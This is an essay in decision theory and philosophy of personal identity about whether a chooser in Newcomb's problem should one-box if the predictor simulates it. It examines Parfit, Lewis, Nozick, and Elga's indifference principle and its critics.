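The preference gives only weak support to the one-self view. A librarian with a hundred copies of an author's last surviving play would also rather save one for certain than gamble on saving all of them, even though the copies are a hundred separate books. Dai asks in the discussion whether his preference reflects a belief in Unification or a separate moral judgement that two identical streams of experience are not worth twice as much as one. The gamble would also probably end the human race, which is a reason to refuse it whatever one thinks about copies.

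A commenter proposed a better test, in which someone else is already sure to keep another 50 copies running. The commenter now found it reasonable to be indifferent between saving one copy and taking the gamble, but still preferred either to switching off all hundred and spending the money on a good time. If identical copies added nothing, that third option would be no worse than the others. Dai acknowledges a similar difficulty, which is that we still care about dying in this world even though exact copies of us may exist in other branches of quantum physics or in other possible worlds. He offers no theory of why the intuition holds in some of these cases and fails in others.

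### Where the match between the two agents ends

The real agent and the simulated agent have matching experiences only until they choose. Afterwards the predictor switches off the simulated agent, and the real agent opens the box. If they are one self only because their experiences match exactly, they stop being one self before anyone receives any money, and step 4 of the argument fails.

A defender could reply that this reading is too strict, because by the same standard nobody would survive any change in their experiences. Perhaps the self that deliberates in both places goes on in the real agent. Zuboff, who holds a view of this sort, writes that if you are killed on your way to visit a friend, you still make the visit, provided that the experience of it, without the death, exists somewhere. A simulated agent who believed this could look forward to spending the million. But it would then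 be relying on a claim about which later experiences continue its present ones, and the likeness between the two agents while they deliberate does not establish that claim.

Even before the choice, a simulated human would not match the original exactly, as Neal grants. If any difference is enough to make two selves, a slightly different shade of paint on the wall would separate the agents. If small differences do not matter, we need to know how large a difference must be to make two selves. Zuboff uses this difficulty to argue for his own view. He says you would still have existed if one of your atoms or memories had been different, and just as fully after another small change. He repeats this step until it covers every conscious being, and concludes that they are all the same self.

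A predictor may also not need to reproduce a person's experiences, since it only has to get the choice right. The forum post *notes on can you control the past* describes a predictor that cannot work out what someone will draw but easily works out whether he will one-box. Its author thinks that a predictor could have run his procedure for deciding such a simple problem in the past, but not the whole of him, with his memories of the wind on his face. He believes that his decision procedure can control what happens after each time something runs it, but he does not believe that he, as a whole person, can control the past.

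A conscious simulation could make the same choice as the real agent for different reasons. Suppose the real agent one-boxes because he wants to be rich, and the simulated agent one-boxes because she thinks it greedy to take both boxes. She predicts him correctly, but she might not want him to get the money. The simulated agent could even have the opposite aims, if a flaw made it always pick the option that served those aims worst, though nobody would build such an agent without a special reason. Neal would still doubt that a crude stand-in could be almost perfectly accurate. But a record of correct predictions does not by itself show that the predictor's simulations share the experiences or wants of the people they simulate.

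### One self cannot wonder which self it is

The one-self view also conflicts with the argument from uncertainty, although both lead to one-boxing. Lewis's two gods can each wonder which god he is because there are two of them. If the real and simulated agents are a single self with a single experience, that self can't wonder which agent it is, just as Samuel Clemens can't wonder whether he is Clemens or Mark Twain once he knows they are the same man.

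If there is only one self, the chooser can have no credence *p* that it is the simulated agent, so CDT's figure of $499,500 for the advantage of one-boxing no longer applies. The single self would instead make one choice that has both agents' effects, and one-boxing would gain it $999,000. One-boxing is better on both calculations, but they are incompatible because only the first allows the chooser to be uncertain which agent it is.

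Zuboff uses a hotel full of drugged sleepers to show how his view changes such reasoning. The organisers either wake everyone or toss a coin many times for each sleeper and wake only those whose tosses match a particular pattern. On the ordinary view of persons, anyone who wakes should conclude that the organisers almost certainly woke everyone. On Zuboff's view this inference fails, because the one self would find itself awake in either case. He still advises it to act as though everyone had woken, since this policy leads to more experiences of being right. The one self could treat Newcomb's problem the same way and ask which policy pays best if followed wherever it is choosing. It would then take one box, without having to estimate the chance that it is simulated.

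One way to keep both the single self and the uncertainty is to accept, as Bostrom does, that one person might have two exactly similar experiences. Such a person could sensibly ask which of the two this experience is, much as a woman who wakes in the dark may not know whether it is two o'clock or five, though she is the same woman at both hours. The simulated agent would then have both a credence about its position and a selfish reason to want the million in the box. But anyone who holds this view accepts that there are two experiences, and so cannot argue that the agents are one person because they share a single experience. Something else would have to make both experiences belong to one person, such as their common origin in the person the predictor scanned.

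## What do theories of personal identity say about a simulated copy?

Philosophers propose theories of personal identity to explain what makes someone at one time the same person as someone at another. The theories were meant for ordinary lives, but philosophers often test them on invented cases in which a person divides or is copied by a machine. A predictor that simulates an agent creates a case of this kind, and the theories imply different answers about whether the simulated copy and the real agent are the same person.

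### One scan and two awakenings

Suppose a predictor gives a woman called Ruth a sleeping drug and scans her brain at 9 a.m. At 10 it starts a simulation. The simulated agent wakes in what looks like a hospital room, hears the rules of Newcomb's problem, deliberates for an hour and chooses. At 11 the predictor ends the simulation and fills the boxes. At noon Ruth, the real agent, wakes in a real room that looks the same, hears the same rules and deliberates for an hour.

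Before the scan, Ruth might ask whether she should expect to wake up as the simulated agent. If the simulated agent suspects that it is simulated, it might ask whether it will survive in Ruth.

The simulated copy's likeness to the real agent doesn't answer either question, because it is only qualitative identity. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, observes that when we worry about our own future, we worry about numerical identity. For example, a man may expect marriage to make him very different while still expecting to be alive afterwards.

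Philosophers test for numerical identity with Leibniz's law, which says that if *x* and *y* are one thing, whatever is true of *x* is true of *y*. The law allows a thing to change over time, but not to have a property and lack it at the same moment. At half past ten the simulated agent is thinking about boxes while Ruth is asleep. At eleven the simulated agent ceases to exist while Ruth continues to live. They therefore seem to be two people.

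Most theories of identity treat the real and simulated Ruth as two people, but they could also be described as one person who is awake in one place and asleep in another, much as one person can have a warm hand and a cold one. When surgeons cut the main connections between the halves of a patient's brain, the patient can have two separate streams of consciousness. Parfit imagines dividing his own mind for ten minutes in a physics exam to try two calculations at once, and thinks he would still be one person. He also imagines two people who came from one divided brain, have lived apart for years and now play tennis without recognising each other. Calling them one person playing against himself would distort what we mean by "person". The simulated agent's hour is much closer to the exam than to the tennis match, so the single-person description is not absurd.

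### Theories that tie a person to a body

According to one family of theories, Ruth goes wherever her body goes, or at least wherever enough of her brain goes to keep a person alive. The philosopher Eric Olson defends a version called *animalism*, which holds that each of us is a human organism and persists as other animals do, whatever happens to our memories.

No part of Ruth's brain or body enters the predictor's computer, so on these theories she should expect to fall asleep at nine and wake at noon. The simulated agent is a new individual. It began to exist at ten o'clock, with apparent memories of a childhood it never had, and it does not survive in Ruth.

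The philosopher Bernard Williams argued for this view by imagining a man called Charlie who wakes up with the memories of Guy Fawkes. Williams concluded that Charlie would not be Fawkes, because whatever gave Charlie those memories could have given them to another man as well, and Fawkes can't be two men. The predictor could likewise run any number of simulations of Ruth.

The usual objection to animalism involves a brain transplant. If surgeons moved Ruth's brain into another woman's head, most people would expect Ruth to wake up in the new body, but an animalist has to say that she stays behind with an empty head. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* reports that animalists generally take this objection seriously but think other considerations outweigh it, such as the fact that each of us seems to have once been a foetus, with no memories or plans to carry forward.

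Even if a bodily theory is right, an agent who has just woken up can't use it to work out whether it is the original or the copy. The encyclopedia describes a machine that puts a person to sleep in one box and builds an exact duplicate in another. Both wake with the same apparent memories and surroundings, and neither can tell whether it is the original. Similarly, Ruth could be certain at nine that she would wake in the real room, and still be unsure at noon whether she was Ruth or the copy.

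### Theories that tie a person to memories and plans

John Locke suggested in the seventeenth century that memory makes someone the same person over time. This can't be quite right. An old woman may remember her career as a lawyer but not the library fine she paid as a student, even though she remembered the fine when she was a lawyer. If memory settled identity, the student would be the lawyer and the lawyer would be the old woman, but the student would not be the old woman.

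Parfit repairs the theory by counting indirect psychological links as well as direct ones. Two people at different times are *psychologically connected* when one has memories of the other's experiences, carries out the other's intentions, or keeps the other's beliefs and character. The connections are strong if, over any day, there are at least half as many as in nearly every actual person's life. *Psychological continuity* consists of overlapping chains of strong connections, so it can link the student to the old woman even if few direct connections hold between them.

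On the psychological theory, the answer depends on how the psychological connections come about. The simulated agent wakes with Ruth's memories because Ruth had them, but a scan carried them over instead of a brain. If continuity needs its normal cause, the psychological theory agrees with the bodily one about Ruth. If any cause will do, the simulated agent at ten continues the woman who fell asleep at nine, and she should expect to wake as the simulated agent. Philosophers who favour psychological theories disagree about whether a person could move from one body to another when a machine copies the contents of a brain. Sydney Shoemaker accepts that this is possible, and Peter Unger does not.

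Allowing psychological continuity to have any cause leads to a contradiction, because the woman asleep in the bed also continues Ruth's psychology. Her beliefs and plans are still in her sleeping brain. If such continuity were enough for identity, Ruth would be both the sleeping woman and the simulated agent, although they are two different individuals.

The simulated agent's own prospects are worse, because none of its thoughts during its hour are passed on to the later Ruth. The two are psychologically connected only by going back to the woman at nine and then forward again. If continuity has to run forward in time, the simulated agent has no continuer after eleven.

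### Repairing the psychological theory

Many psychological theorists avoid the contradiction with a *non-branching* condition: a later being is Ruth only if it continues her psychology and no other being does so at that time. If a scan can preserve psychological continuity, there are two candidates at ten, so neither is Ruth. On this view, she ceases to exist because a computer started running elsewhere in the building, even though nobody touched her.

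Even more oddly, the condition taken literally implies that Ruth would come back into existence after an hour's absence, because the simulation is over after eleven and the sleeping woman is again the only candidate. Under a stricter version, any branching ends a person for good. Ruth would then not come back, but the woman who opens the boxes would not be the woman the predictor scanned.

Baber (2015), in *Occasional Identity or Occasional Reference?*, shows what is wrong with such conditions by imagining an amoeba that loses half of its cytoplasm and grows back to normal size. The amoeba seems to survive, and it is hard to see why its survival should depend on whether the lost half has become another amoeba. Similarly, what happens in the predictor's computer seems irrelevant to whether Ruth is still alive in bed.

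Nozick proposed a less strict condition in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981). On his *closest continuer* theory, a later being is Ruth if it continues her closely enough and no other candidate continues her as closely. The sleeping woman has Ruth's brain and body as well as her psychology, so she is Ruth, and the simulated agent is somebody else. Ruth should expect to wake only at noon. The simulated agent does not survive as the later Ruth, because she does not continue it.

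The theory gives the answer most people would expect, but it makes the simulated agent's identity depend on what happens to someone else. If the sleeping drug had killed Ruth at half past nine, the simulated agent would have been her only continuer and might have been close enough to count as her, even though its thoughts during that hour would have been the same as if she had lived.

David Chalmers considered this kind of dependence in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), which asks whether people could survive by uploading themselves to a computer. If the procedure leaves the original unharmed, the upload naturally seems to be someone else. But then it is hard to see how destroying the original could turn the upload into that person. Chalmers contrasts this with a gradual procedure, in which engineers replace 1 per cent of a brain at a time with electronics that do the same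 job. No single replacement seems to end the person's life, so the fully electronic person at the end seems to be the original person. The predictor's scan is like the first procedure, because it leaves Ruth intact and replaces nothing. Someone could therefore believe that gradual uploading preserves a person and still deny that the simulated agent is Ruth.

### Two people who share a past

David Lewis tried to keep the psychological theory without a non-branching condition. In "Survival and Identity" (1976), he treated a person as a series of brief *stages* joined by psychological continuity. On this view, when someone divides, there were two people all along, who shared their stages before the split, as two roads may share a stretch before they fork.

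If a scan can preserve continuity, "Ruth" was the name of two people from birth. One person's life ends in the computer at eleven, and the other wakes at noon. The simulated agent did have the childhood it remembers, but the simulated agent does not survive in the real one. Before the scan, both people have the thought "I shall wake as the simulated agent", and it can't be about only one of them.

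In *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters* (1976), Parfit objects that this makes the number of people in a room depend on what will happen later. He compares it to claiming that East and West Germany were already two nations before 1945. On the view he criticises, Ruth would always have been four people if the predictor ran three simulations of her, but only one if it cancelled the experiment.

Parfit also objects to Lewis's attempt to reconcile the common-sense view that identity is what matters in survival with the view that psychological continuity is what matters. Suppose the short-lived person, before the scan, wants to be alive next year. Someone who continues his present stage will be alive then, but it will be the other person, and Parfit says this is the wrong person.

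Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"*, replies that the short-lived person can't have a wish about himself alone, because he shares all his thoughts with the other. The two can only wish in the plural, either weakly ("let at least one of us survive") or strongly ("let all of us survive"). Lewis thinks the weak wish is the one that matters. His example is a kind of insurance from a novel by Justin Leiber. A company records your mind from time to time and, if you die in an accident, plays the latest recording into the blank brain of a new body. Anyone who would find this fairly satisfactory has mainly the weak wish.

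The reply works for Ruth before the scan, because at least one of the people she is at that point will survive. It doesn't help the simulated agent at half past ten, who by then shares no stages with anyone else. The agent's wish to go on living is now about itself alone, and that wish won't be satisfied. The insured man is in the same position when his car leaves the road and he remembers that his last recording was on Tuesday.

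### Parfit's argument that identity is not what matters

Parfit draws a different lesson from such cases. He imagines that he is an identical triplet, and that an accident fatally injures his body and his brothers' brains. Surgeons divide his brain and put half in each brother's body. Two people wake up, each with his character and apparent memories of his life. Surgeons could not do this now, but people have survived with only one hemisphere working, and Parfit supposes that either half of his brain could support all his abilities.

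Parfit considers what would happen to him if each half of his brain were transplanted into a different body. He can't be only one of the two resulting people, since nothing favours one over the other. If he is both, we have to say strange things, such as that a tennis match between them has the same person on both sides. If he is neither, he has died. Parfit asks, "How could a double success be a failure?", since he would have survived if only one of the transplants had succeeded.

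Parfit thinks these are different descriptions of the same outcome. Once we know that there will be two people, each with half his brain and all his psychology, we know everything that happens. He compares asking which description is true to asking whether the French Socialist Party ceased to exist when it split in 1881 or lived on as one of the new parties. He thinks the best description is that neither person is him, but that the choice of description doesn't affect how he should feel about the operation.

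Parfit explains why he need not fear division by separating two parts of personal identity. The first is *relation R*, which is psychological connectedness or continuity with the right kind of cause. The second is *uniqueness*, which means that R holds between him and only one future person. Division removes uniqueness but not R, because his relation to the first brother is exactly what it would have been if the second operation had failed, and he would have survived then. Parfit concludes that R contains what matters in survival and that uniqueness adds little. He compares someone who regards division as death to someone who thinks that a drug that doubles his remaining years would kill him. The only difference is that, in division, the extra years are lived at the same time.

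In the cases so far, R has had its normal cause, the survival of part of a brain. Parfit argues that any cause will do, because only the effect matters. Artificial eyes, for example, would be as good as ordinary sight if they gave a blind person the same sensations and the same knowledge of her surroundings. He allows that we may care a little about keeping the same brain, as people care about keeping their actual wedding ring rather than an exact replica.

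On this view, there is no hidden fact about whether Ruth will wake as the simulated agent. She will be R-related to both the simulated agent at ten and the woman who wakes at noon. If the simulated hour were going to be painful, she would have a self-interested reason to prevent it.

### What the simulated agent has at stake

The simulated agent's relation to the later Ruth is less straightforward, because R doesn't run forward from one to the other. In Parfit's nearest case, a scanner on Earth sends his blueprint to Mars, where another machine builds a Replica of him. The scanner leaves him alive but damages his heart, so he will die within days, while the Replica will live for another forty years. The Replica continues him as he was when he was scanned, but not as he is afterwards. Parfit claims that his relation to the Replica still contains almost everything that matters in survival.

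Parfit defends this with the example of a sleeping pill he had actually taken. Someone who takes the pill can stay awake for an hour, but in the morning he remembers nothing from the second half of it. Nothing he thinks or decides in that half-hour carries over to the morning, so if he solves a problem, he has to leave himself a letter. Parfit once found such a letter under his razor. Yet nobody taking the pill thinks of the end of the half-hour as death.

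Ruth's case is even closer to the pill than Parfit's own case is. He and his Replica are awake at the same time and can talk by television, whereas the simulated agent's hour is over before Ruth wakes. Someone wakes with Ruth's memories, thinks for an hour and loses consciousness, and then someone wakes with the same memories and no recollection of that hour. The difference from the pill is that a computer did the thinking in that hour. If Parfit is right that the cause of R is unimportant, this difference is unimportant too.

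The simulated agent would then have a selfish reason to take one box. If the man who had taken the pill could press a button before he fell asleep and put a million dollars in his account, he would press it for his own benefit, even though he wouldn't remember it when he woke. The simulated agent can do much the same for Ruth. It can have a weight of concern *k* close to 1 without being Ruth or feeling any sympathy for her.

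This reason is weaker the longer the two lives overlap. Parfit thinks an overlap of ten minutes or ten days makes little difference, and cites Nozick in support, but he agrees that a Replica who had lived apart from him for forty years would be a poor substitute for survival. A simulated agent would therefore have less at stake if the predictor ran the simulation through decades of subjective time. Even so, a follower of CDT needs only a very small *k* to one-box.

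Parfit's argument concerns what it is rational to care about, and it might not persuade an egoist who regards the later Ruth as someone else. Parfit would say that such an agent cares greatly about a distinction that matters very little, but under CDT the agent should still take both boxes.

### Replies from those who think identity matters

The sleeping pill case doesn't support Parfit by itself, because the man who takes the pill and the man who wakes up are the same person on almost every theory. Someone who thinks identity matters can say that this is why he would press the button. The simulated agent can't be sure that it is the same person as the real agent, so Parfit needs his argument from division to extend the lesson of the pill to the simulation.

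A defender of identity can question that argument's assumption that uniqueness is unimportant. Some things are valuable because of facts outside them. Whether a runner wins, for example, depends partly on how the other runners do. Survival might be similar, so that the success of the second operation could take it away. This shows that outside facts can matter, but Parfit needs only the weaker claim that they don't matter enough here to make two successful operations as bad as death, just as a runner who ties for first loses something but is still far better off than one who comes last.

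Lewis had a more general reason to resist Parfit's view. He wrote in 1976 that if philosophy and common sense disagreed about what matters in survival, we would have to side with common sense, or we would find it hard to believe our own philosophy. Parfit admits that his view is hardest to believe when the original and the Replica are both alive. The man on Earth has to direct his concern back to the moment before he pressed the button and then forward along the Replica's life on Mars, instead of simply looking forward to that life. Parfit is not surprised that this is difficult, and doesn't think the difficulty counts for much against his view.

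But the man who has taken the pill finds it easy to look forward to breakfast, although nothing from his present half-hour will carry over to the person who eats it. If R were all that guided his concern, he would need the same manoeuvre to do so. Believers in identity can explain the contrast by saying that he will be at breakfast, whereas the man on Earth will never be on Mars. Parfit has to attribute it to habit, since people have taken such pills and nobody has had a Replica. He may be right, but the contrast gives the simulated agent some reason to doubt that Ruth's million would be as good as its own.

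Parfit also concedes that identity could matter if each of us were something beyond a brain, a body and a series of experiences, such as a soul. There would then be a fact about whether Ruth's soul woke in the computer, in the bed or in neither. He rejects this view for lack of evidence, and points out that nobody could discover the answer because every candidate would claim to be the original.

In *What Matters in Survival*, Ehring (2021) takes Parfit's scepticism further. He argues that no relation to a future person, whether identity or R, gives anyone a basic reason for the special concern we have for ourselves. If he is right, neither the simulated agent nor Ruth has such a reason to want Ruth to be rich this afternoon.

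## If there are two selves, how likely is it that you are the simulated one?

A simulated agent's concern for the real one affects the decision only if the chooser thinks it might be the simulated agent. Neal sets the credence *p* of being simulated at one half because nothing the chooser knows favours either possibility. But someone who remembers thirty years of ordinary human life might take those memories as strong evidence that they are the real agent.

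Someone who thinks identical minds are a single mind can't divide credence between them, though *Objective Probability and the Mind-Body Relation* (2017) argues that such a person should reach the same credences in another way.

### A message to Dr. Evil

*Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004), by the philosopher Adam Elga, gives the best-known argument for a probability of one half. In its thought experiment, Dr. Evil is about to destroy the Earth from an impregnable battlestation on the moon when he receives a message from the Philosophy Defense Force, which he knows never lies. The Force tells him that it has built a replica of the battlestation in its laboratory, containing a duplicate of him called Dup. Dup's experiences match Dr. Evil's at every moment, so Dup is reading the same message. The Force will treat Dup well if he surrenders within ten minutes and torture him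 if he doesn't.

Elga thinks Dr. Evil should reason that he is in exactly the same state as his duplicate, Dup, so he may be Dup, and his plans are not worth the risk of torture. Elga rejects the alternative, that Dr. Evil was certain of who he was before the message came and what the Force does to a duplicate need not concern him. If he is Dup, he is the one who would be tortured, so his ordinary fear of pain is enough to make him surrender.

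Elga compares this to the case of O'Leary, who is locked in the boot of his car overnight. O'Leary knows that he will wake briefly at one o'clock and again at two, and that by two he will have forgotten the earlier waking. When he wakes at one, he can't tell from his memory whether it is one or two, because he remembers no earlier waking at either time.

Dr. Evil's memories of his childhood are just as unhelpful, since Dup has them too. Elga does not conclude that Dr. Evil should distrust them altogether. They accurately record what happened to Dr. Evil, and the only doubt is whether the man remembering those events lived through them. Similarly, an agent who wakes with Ruth's memories in front of two boxes can be sure that Ruth had the childhood it remembers without being sure that it is Ruth.

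### Elga's indifference principle

Elga states his rule in terms of *centred worlds*. A centred world is a possible world together with a particular individual and a particular time, so it specifies a complete predicament that someone could be in. Two centred worlds are *similar* if they meet two conditions:

1. They belong to the same possible world, so they differ at most in who the individual is or what time it is.
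2. The two individuals, at those times, are in states that they could not tell apart from the inside.

The principle is that "similar centered worlds deserve equal credence". O'Leary should think one o'clock and two o'clock equally likely, and Dr. Evil should give equal credence to being Dr. Evil and being Dup. The times can differ, so the principle also covers Ruth's case, in which the simulated agent deliberates at ten and the real one at noon. The simulation doesn't have to be perfect either, as long as neither agent can detect the difference.

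The first condition keeps the principle from requiring too much. A brain in a vat could have experiences just like yours, but if you believe there is no such brain, it exists only in some other possible world. Elga thinks it would be absurd to give that world the same credence as the one you think you live in. Similarly, the principle gives a chooser in Newcomb's problem a credence of one half in being simulated only if we assume that the predictor runs exactly one simulation. It does not determine how likely the predictor is to use simulations.

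### How Elga derives the principle

Elga's argument uses three experiments on a man called Al, who knows the procedure in advance. In *Duplication*, researchers duplicate Al and his surroundings while he sleeps, and Al and the duplicate wake in indistinguishable states. *Toss and Duplication* adds the toss of a coin with a 10 per cent chance of landing heads. The researchers make the duplicate however the coin lands, so the toss should not affect Al's credence about who he is.

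When Al wakes in Toss and Duplication, the coin may have landed heads or tails, and he may be Al or the duplicate, so he could be in any of four situations. Elga makes three claims about Al's credences.

1. His credence in heads should be 10 per cent, because he knows the coin's bias and has learned nothing about how it landed.
2. If he learned that he was Al, his credence in heads should still be 10 per cent, because the coin has no influence on who he is.
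3. If he learned that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate, his credence in heads should again be 10 per cent.

Equal credence follows by arithmetic. By the second claim, "tails and Al" is nine times as likely as "heads and Al", and by the third, so is "tails and duplicate". The two tails situations are therefore equally likely. Tails has a total credence of 90 per cent, so each gets 45 per cent. "Heads and Al" gets a ninth of that, 5 per cent, and the remaining 5 per cent goes to "heads and duplicate". Al's credence in being Al is therefore 45 plus 5, or 50 per cent.

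Elga calls the third claim controversial and defends it with a thought experiment called *Coma*. The researchers toss the coin and duplicate Al as before, but they let only Al wake if the coin lands heads and only the duplicate wake if it lands tails. The other stays in a coma. Whoever wakes knows exactly what Al hypothetically learns in the third claim. Elga argues that this person's credence in heads should be 10 per cent, because Al had that credence when he went to sleep and has neither gained nor lost any information about the coin since then.

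Someone might object that a man who wakes up remembering Al's life should conclude that he is Al, and therefore that the coin landed heads. Elga replies that whoever woke would reach this conclusion, however the coin landed. Al worried about tails the night before, and it would be odd if he could foresee then that whoever woke would be right to feel relieved.

### What the critics leave standing

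Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021) argue in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario* that Elga's defence of the third claim is circular. They say Al's information about the coin does change overnight. He went to sleep knowing he was Al. When he wakes in Coma he no longer knows this, but he knows that he is Al if and only if the coin landed heads. His view of the coin should therefore depend on how likely he already thought it was that he would be Al.

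Let *a* be the credence in being Al that he would have on waking in Toss and Duplication. By Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising credences in the light of evidence, his credence in heads on waking in Coma should be

0.1*a* / (0.1*a* + 0.9(1 − *a*)).

If *a* is one half, this comes to 10 per cent, as Elga says. But if Al is 90 per cent sure that he is Al, it comes to 50 per cent. Azhar and colleagues find no inconsistency in these credences, and reasoning back from them only gives the value of *a* that Al started with. So the third claim holds only if Al already gives equal credence to being Al and being the duplicate, which is what Elga set out to prove.

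Elga replied to them by email that the circularity disappears if we accept the third claim as an independently plausible premise. His point about the relieved sleeper does make it somewhat plausible. If everyone who woke in Coma trusted their memories, nine out of ten would be wrong about the coin. But this counts against trusting memories only if we want a rule that serves Al and the duplicate equally well, and someone who doubts the indifference principle may not want one.

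Azhar and colleagues still think it reasonable to adopt equal credences when there is no reason to favour either possibility, and they agree that Dr. Evil should surrender if he fears torture more than he enjoys his evil plans. They deny only that logic requires him to adopt equal credences.

Marcoci (2018), in *Monty Hall saves Dr. Evil*, traces Elga's argument to a familiar mistake about probability. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a prize. The host, who knows where the prize is, opens another door with nothing behind it and offers the contestant the remaining one. Switching wins two times in three, because the host had to open the door he did if the prize is behind the remaining door, but could have opened either of the other two if the contestant's first choice was right. Many people think the two closed doors are equally likely to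 hide the prize, so they stay with their first choice.

People who stay with their first door in the Monty Hall problem overlook that the host's action was more likely on one hypothesis than on the other. Al would make a similar mistake if he was fairly sure he was Al but ignored that Al is more likely to be awake if the coin landed heads. Marcoci argues in his doctoral thesis, *Formal explorations in collective and individual rationality* (2017), that all existing justifications of the principle make this mistake. If he is right, the principle has not been proved, but it might still be true.

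Other defences of the principle also need their own premises. In *Self-Locating Uncertainty and the Origin of Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2014), Charles Sebens and Sean Carroll derive equal credences for Dr. Evil from the premise that his credence in being on the moon should not depend on what happens elsewhere in the universe. *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations* (2024) notes that the laws of probability do not imply Elga's principle, so any defence of it must rely on assumptions about what is plausible.

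The philosopher Brian Weatherson objected in 2005 that Al may not be able to give a precise credence, and suggested that he might have a range of credences instead. As Azhar and colleagues report his argument, Weatherson distinguishes *risky* propositions, for which we have good reason to assign a particular probability, from *uncertain* ones, for which we do not. Before Al sleeps, the result of the coin toss is risky. When he wakes in Coma, the result is tied to who he is, which is uncertain, so the result becomes uncertain too.

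This objection would undermine Neal's figure of one half, but it need not affect his advice. If the chooser has full concern for the real agent, CDT favours one-boxing for any *p* above 1/1001, so a chooser whose credence ranges from 0.2 to 0.8 should still take one box. CDT would fail to give an answer only if the range extended from above 1/1001 to below it.

*Against Self-Location* (2024) goes further and argues that when people bet or make other practical decisions, credences of this kind only express their practical goals. In Newcomb's problem, for example, CDT's advice depends on *p* and the weight of concern *k* only through the quantity *pk*/(1 − *p*). One chooser might give equal credence to being real and being simulated and, if simulated, would value a dollar for the real agent at a fifth of a cent. Another might care fully about the real agent but put the odds at 500 to 1 against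 being simulated. Both would make the same choice whatever sums were in the boxes, so we can't tell from their choices who has the higher credence in being simulated and who has the greater concern for the real agent.

The principle also has strange consequences that make Elga uneasy. Dr. Evil could have protected himself by filling his battlestation with hundreds of brains in vats, each in the same state as his own and each facing torture if it surrendered. He would then have to conclude that he was probably one of those brains. The Force could respond with thousands of brains that faced torture if they did not surrender, and Dr. Evil with millions more. The fate of the Earth could then depend on this "brain race".

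The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz rejected the principle on his blog because of similar cases. If you believed the future would contain many deceived brains in your present state, you would have to doubt whether you had hands. *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026) mentions a version of this difficulty in cosmology, where some theories predict vast numbers of brains that form by chance. Elga accepts the consequence. He thinks we may dismiss the hypothesis that most of our beliefs about the world are false, but not the hypothesis that we are one of the copies we believe exist.

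A predictor could also increase the number of copies by running simulations whose choices it ignores, but this would not change what a follower of CDT should do. Suppose the predictor runs one simulation that counts and one that it ignores. The chooser's credence in being simulated rises to two thirds, but its credence in being the simulation that counts is only one third. The gain from one-boxing is then $333,000. More ignored copies would reduce this gain but never make it negative, because they lower the probabilities of being the real agent and of being the simulation that counts by the same proportion.

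### When the predictor may not run a simulation

Elga's principle does not give a full answer if the number of copies is uncertain. Cooper and colleagues' predictor, which is right 75 per cent of the time, simulates the chooser only if a fair coin lands tails.

This resembles the Sleeping Beauty problem, which *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (Elga, 2000) made widely known. Researchers put someone to sleep for two days and flip a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and a drug makes her forget each waking. When she wakes, what should her credence in heads be? *Halfers* answer one half, because she always knew that she would wake at least once. *Thirders* answer one third, because if the experiment were repeated many times, a third of the wakings would follow heads.

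Elga's indifference principle requires her to treat the two tails wakings as equally likely, since they belong to the same possible world. *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* stresses that the principle does not cover the heads waking, which belongs to a different possible world. Halfers and thirders can both accept the principle.

For Cooper and colleagues' predictor, the two views give these credences and gains, assuming that the simulated agent cares fully about the real one.

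| | Halfing | Thirding |
|---|---|---|
| Credence: heads, and the chooser is real | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Credence: tails, and the chooser is real | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Credence: tails, and the chooser is simulated | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| CDT's gain from one-boxing | $249,250 | $332,667 |

A halfer's expected gain from taking one box instead of two is 1/4 × $1,000,000 − 3/4 × $1,000, and a thirder's is 1/3 × $1,000,000 − 2/3 × $1,000. Both amounts are positive, so both should take one box.

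We can compare these figures with the value of each plan before the problem begins. An agent who plans to one-box has a 75 per cent chance of the million, so the plan has an expected value of $750,000. An agent who plans to two-box has a 25 per cent chance of the million and is sure of the extra $1,000, so that plan has an expected value of $251,000. One-boxing is better by $499,000.

The value of the plan is exactly one and a half times the thirder's gain. The thirder's figure is the average gain per chooser, and the procedure contains one and a half choosers on average, because there is one on heads and two on tails. The halfer's figure has no such relation to the value of the plan.

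The difference can affect what a follower of CDT does. Suppose the clear box holds $400,000 instead of $1,000. Planning to one-box is still worth $750,000, while planning to two-box is worth $650,000. A thirder expects to gain about $66,667 by one-boxing, and so follows the better plan. A halfer expects to lose $50,000 by one-boxing, and so takes both boxes.

This shows that CDT combined with thirding does what the agent would have wanted to commit itself to, but it does not prove that thirding is the correct view of probability. A halfer could answer that credences should fit the evidence, whether or not they lead to profitable choices. But halfing also has an awkward result. If a halfer found out that she was the real agent, her credence that the fair coin had landed heads would rise to two thirds.

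### Matching CDT to the best advance policy

Cooper and colleagues ask how far this agreement extends. A *policy* assigns a probability to each act, such as one-boxing with probability 0.9. The best advance policy has the highest expected utility when the agent considers, as EDT requires, everything that would go along with following it. A follower of CDT may judge policies differently in advance. For example, if the predictor relied on a DNA sample from the agent's birth, a follower of CDT would see no benefit in committing to one-boxing at any later time.

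The economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1997 that if all the other choosers are exact copies of the agent, an agent using CDT with thirding can always accept the policy that is best to choose in advance, in the sense that no copy gains by being the only one to depart from it. Cooper and colleagues extend the result to predictors and twins who are not exact copies, as long as the agent uses the same utility function in every position it might occupy.

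They begin with cases in which a fixed number of simulations would reproduce the other party's behaviour exactly. They then show that, in other cases, adding simulations can approximate the behaviour as closely as we like, as long as it never jumps when the agent's policy changes slightly. The best advance policies of these approximations converge on those of the original problem. If the behaviour also changes smoothly, they can choose credences for the original problem itself that make its best policy acceptable to CDT.

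But CDT may also accept bad policies. In the case of the bank-robbing twins, the real Dorothea does best by keeping silent with a probability of about 0.88, but CDT also accepts a probability of about 0.36. That is the worst policy she could follow, with an expected utility of about 1.68, compared with about 2.19 for the best.

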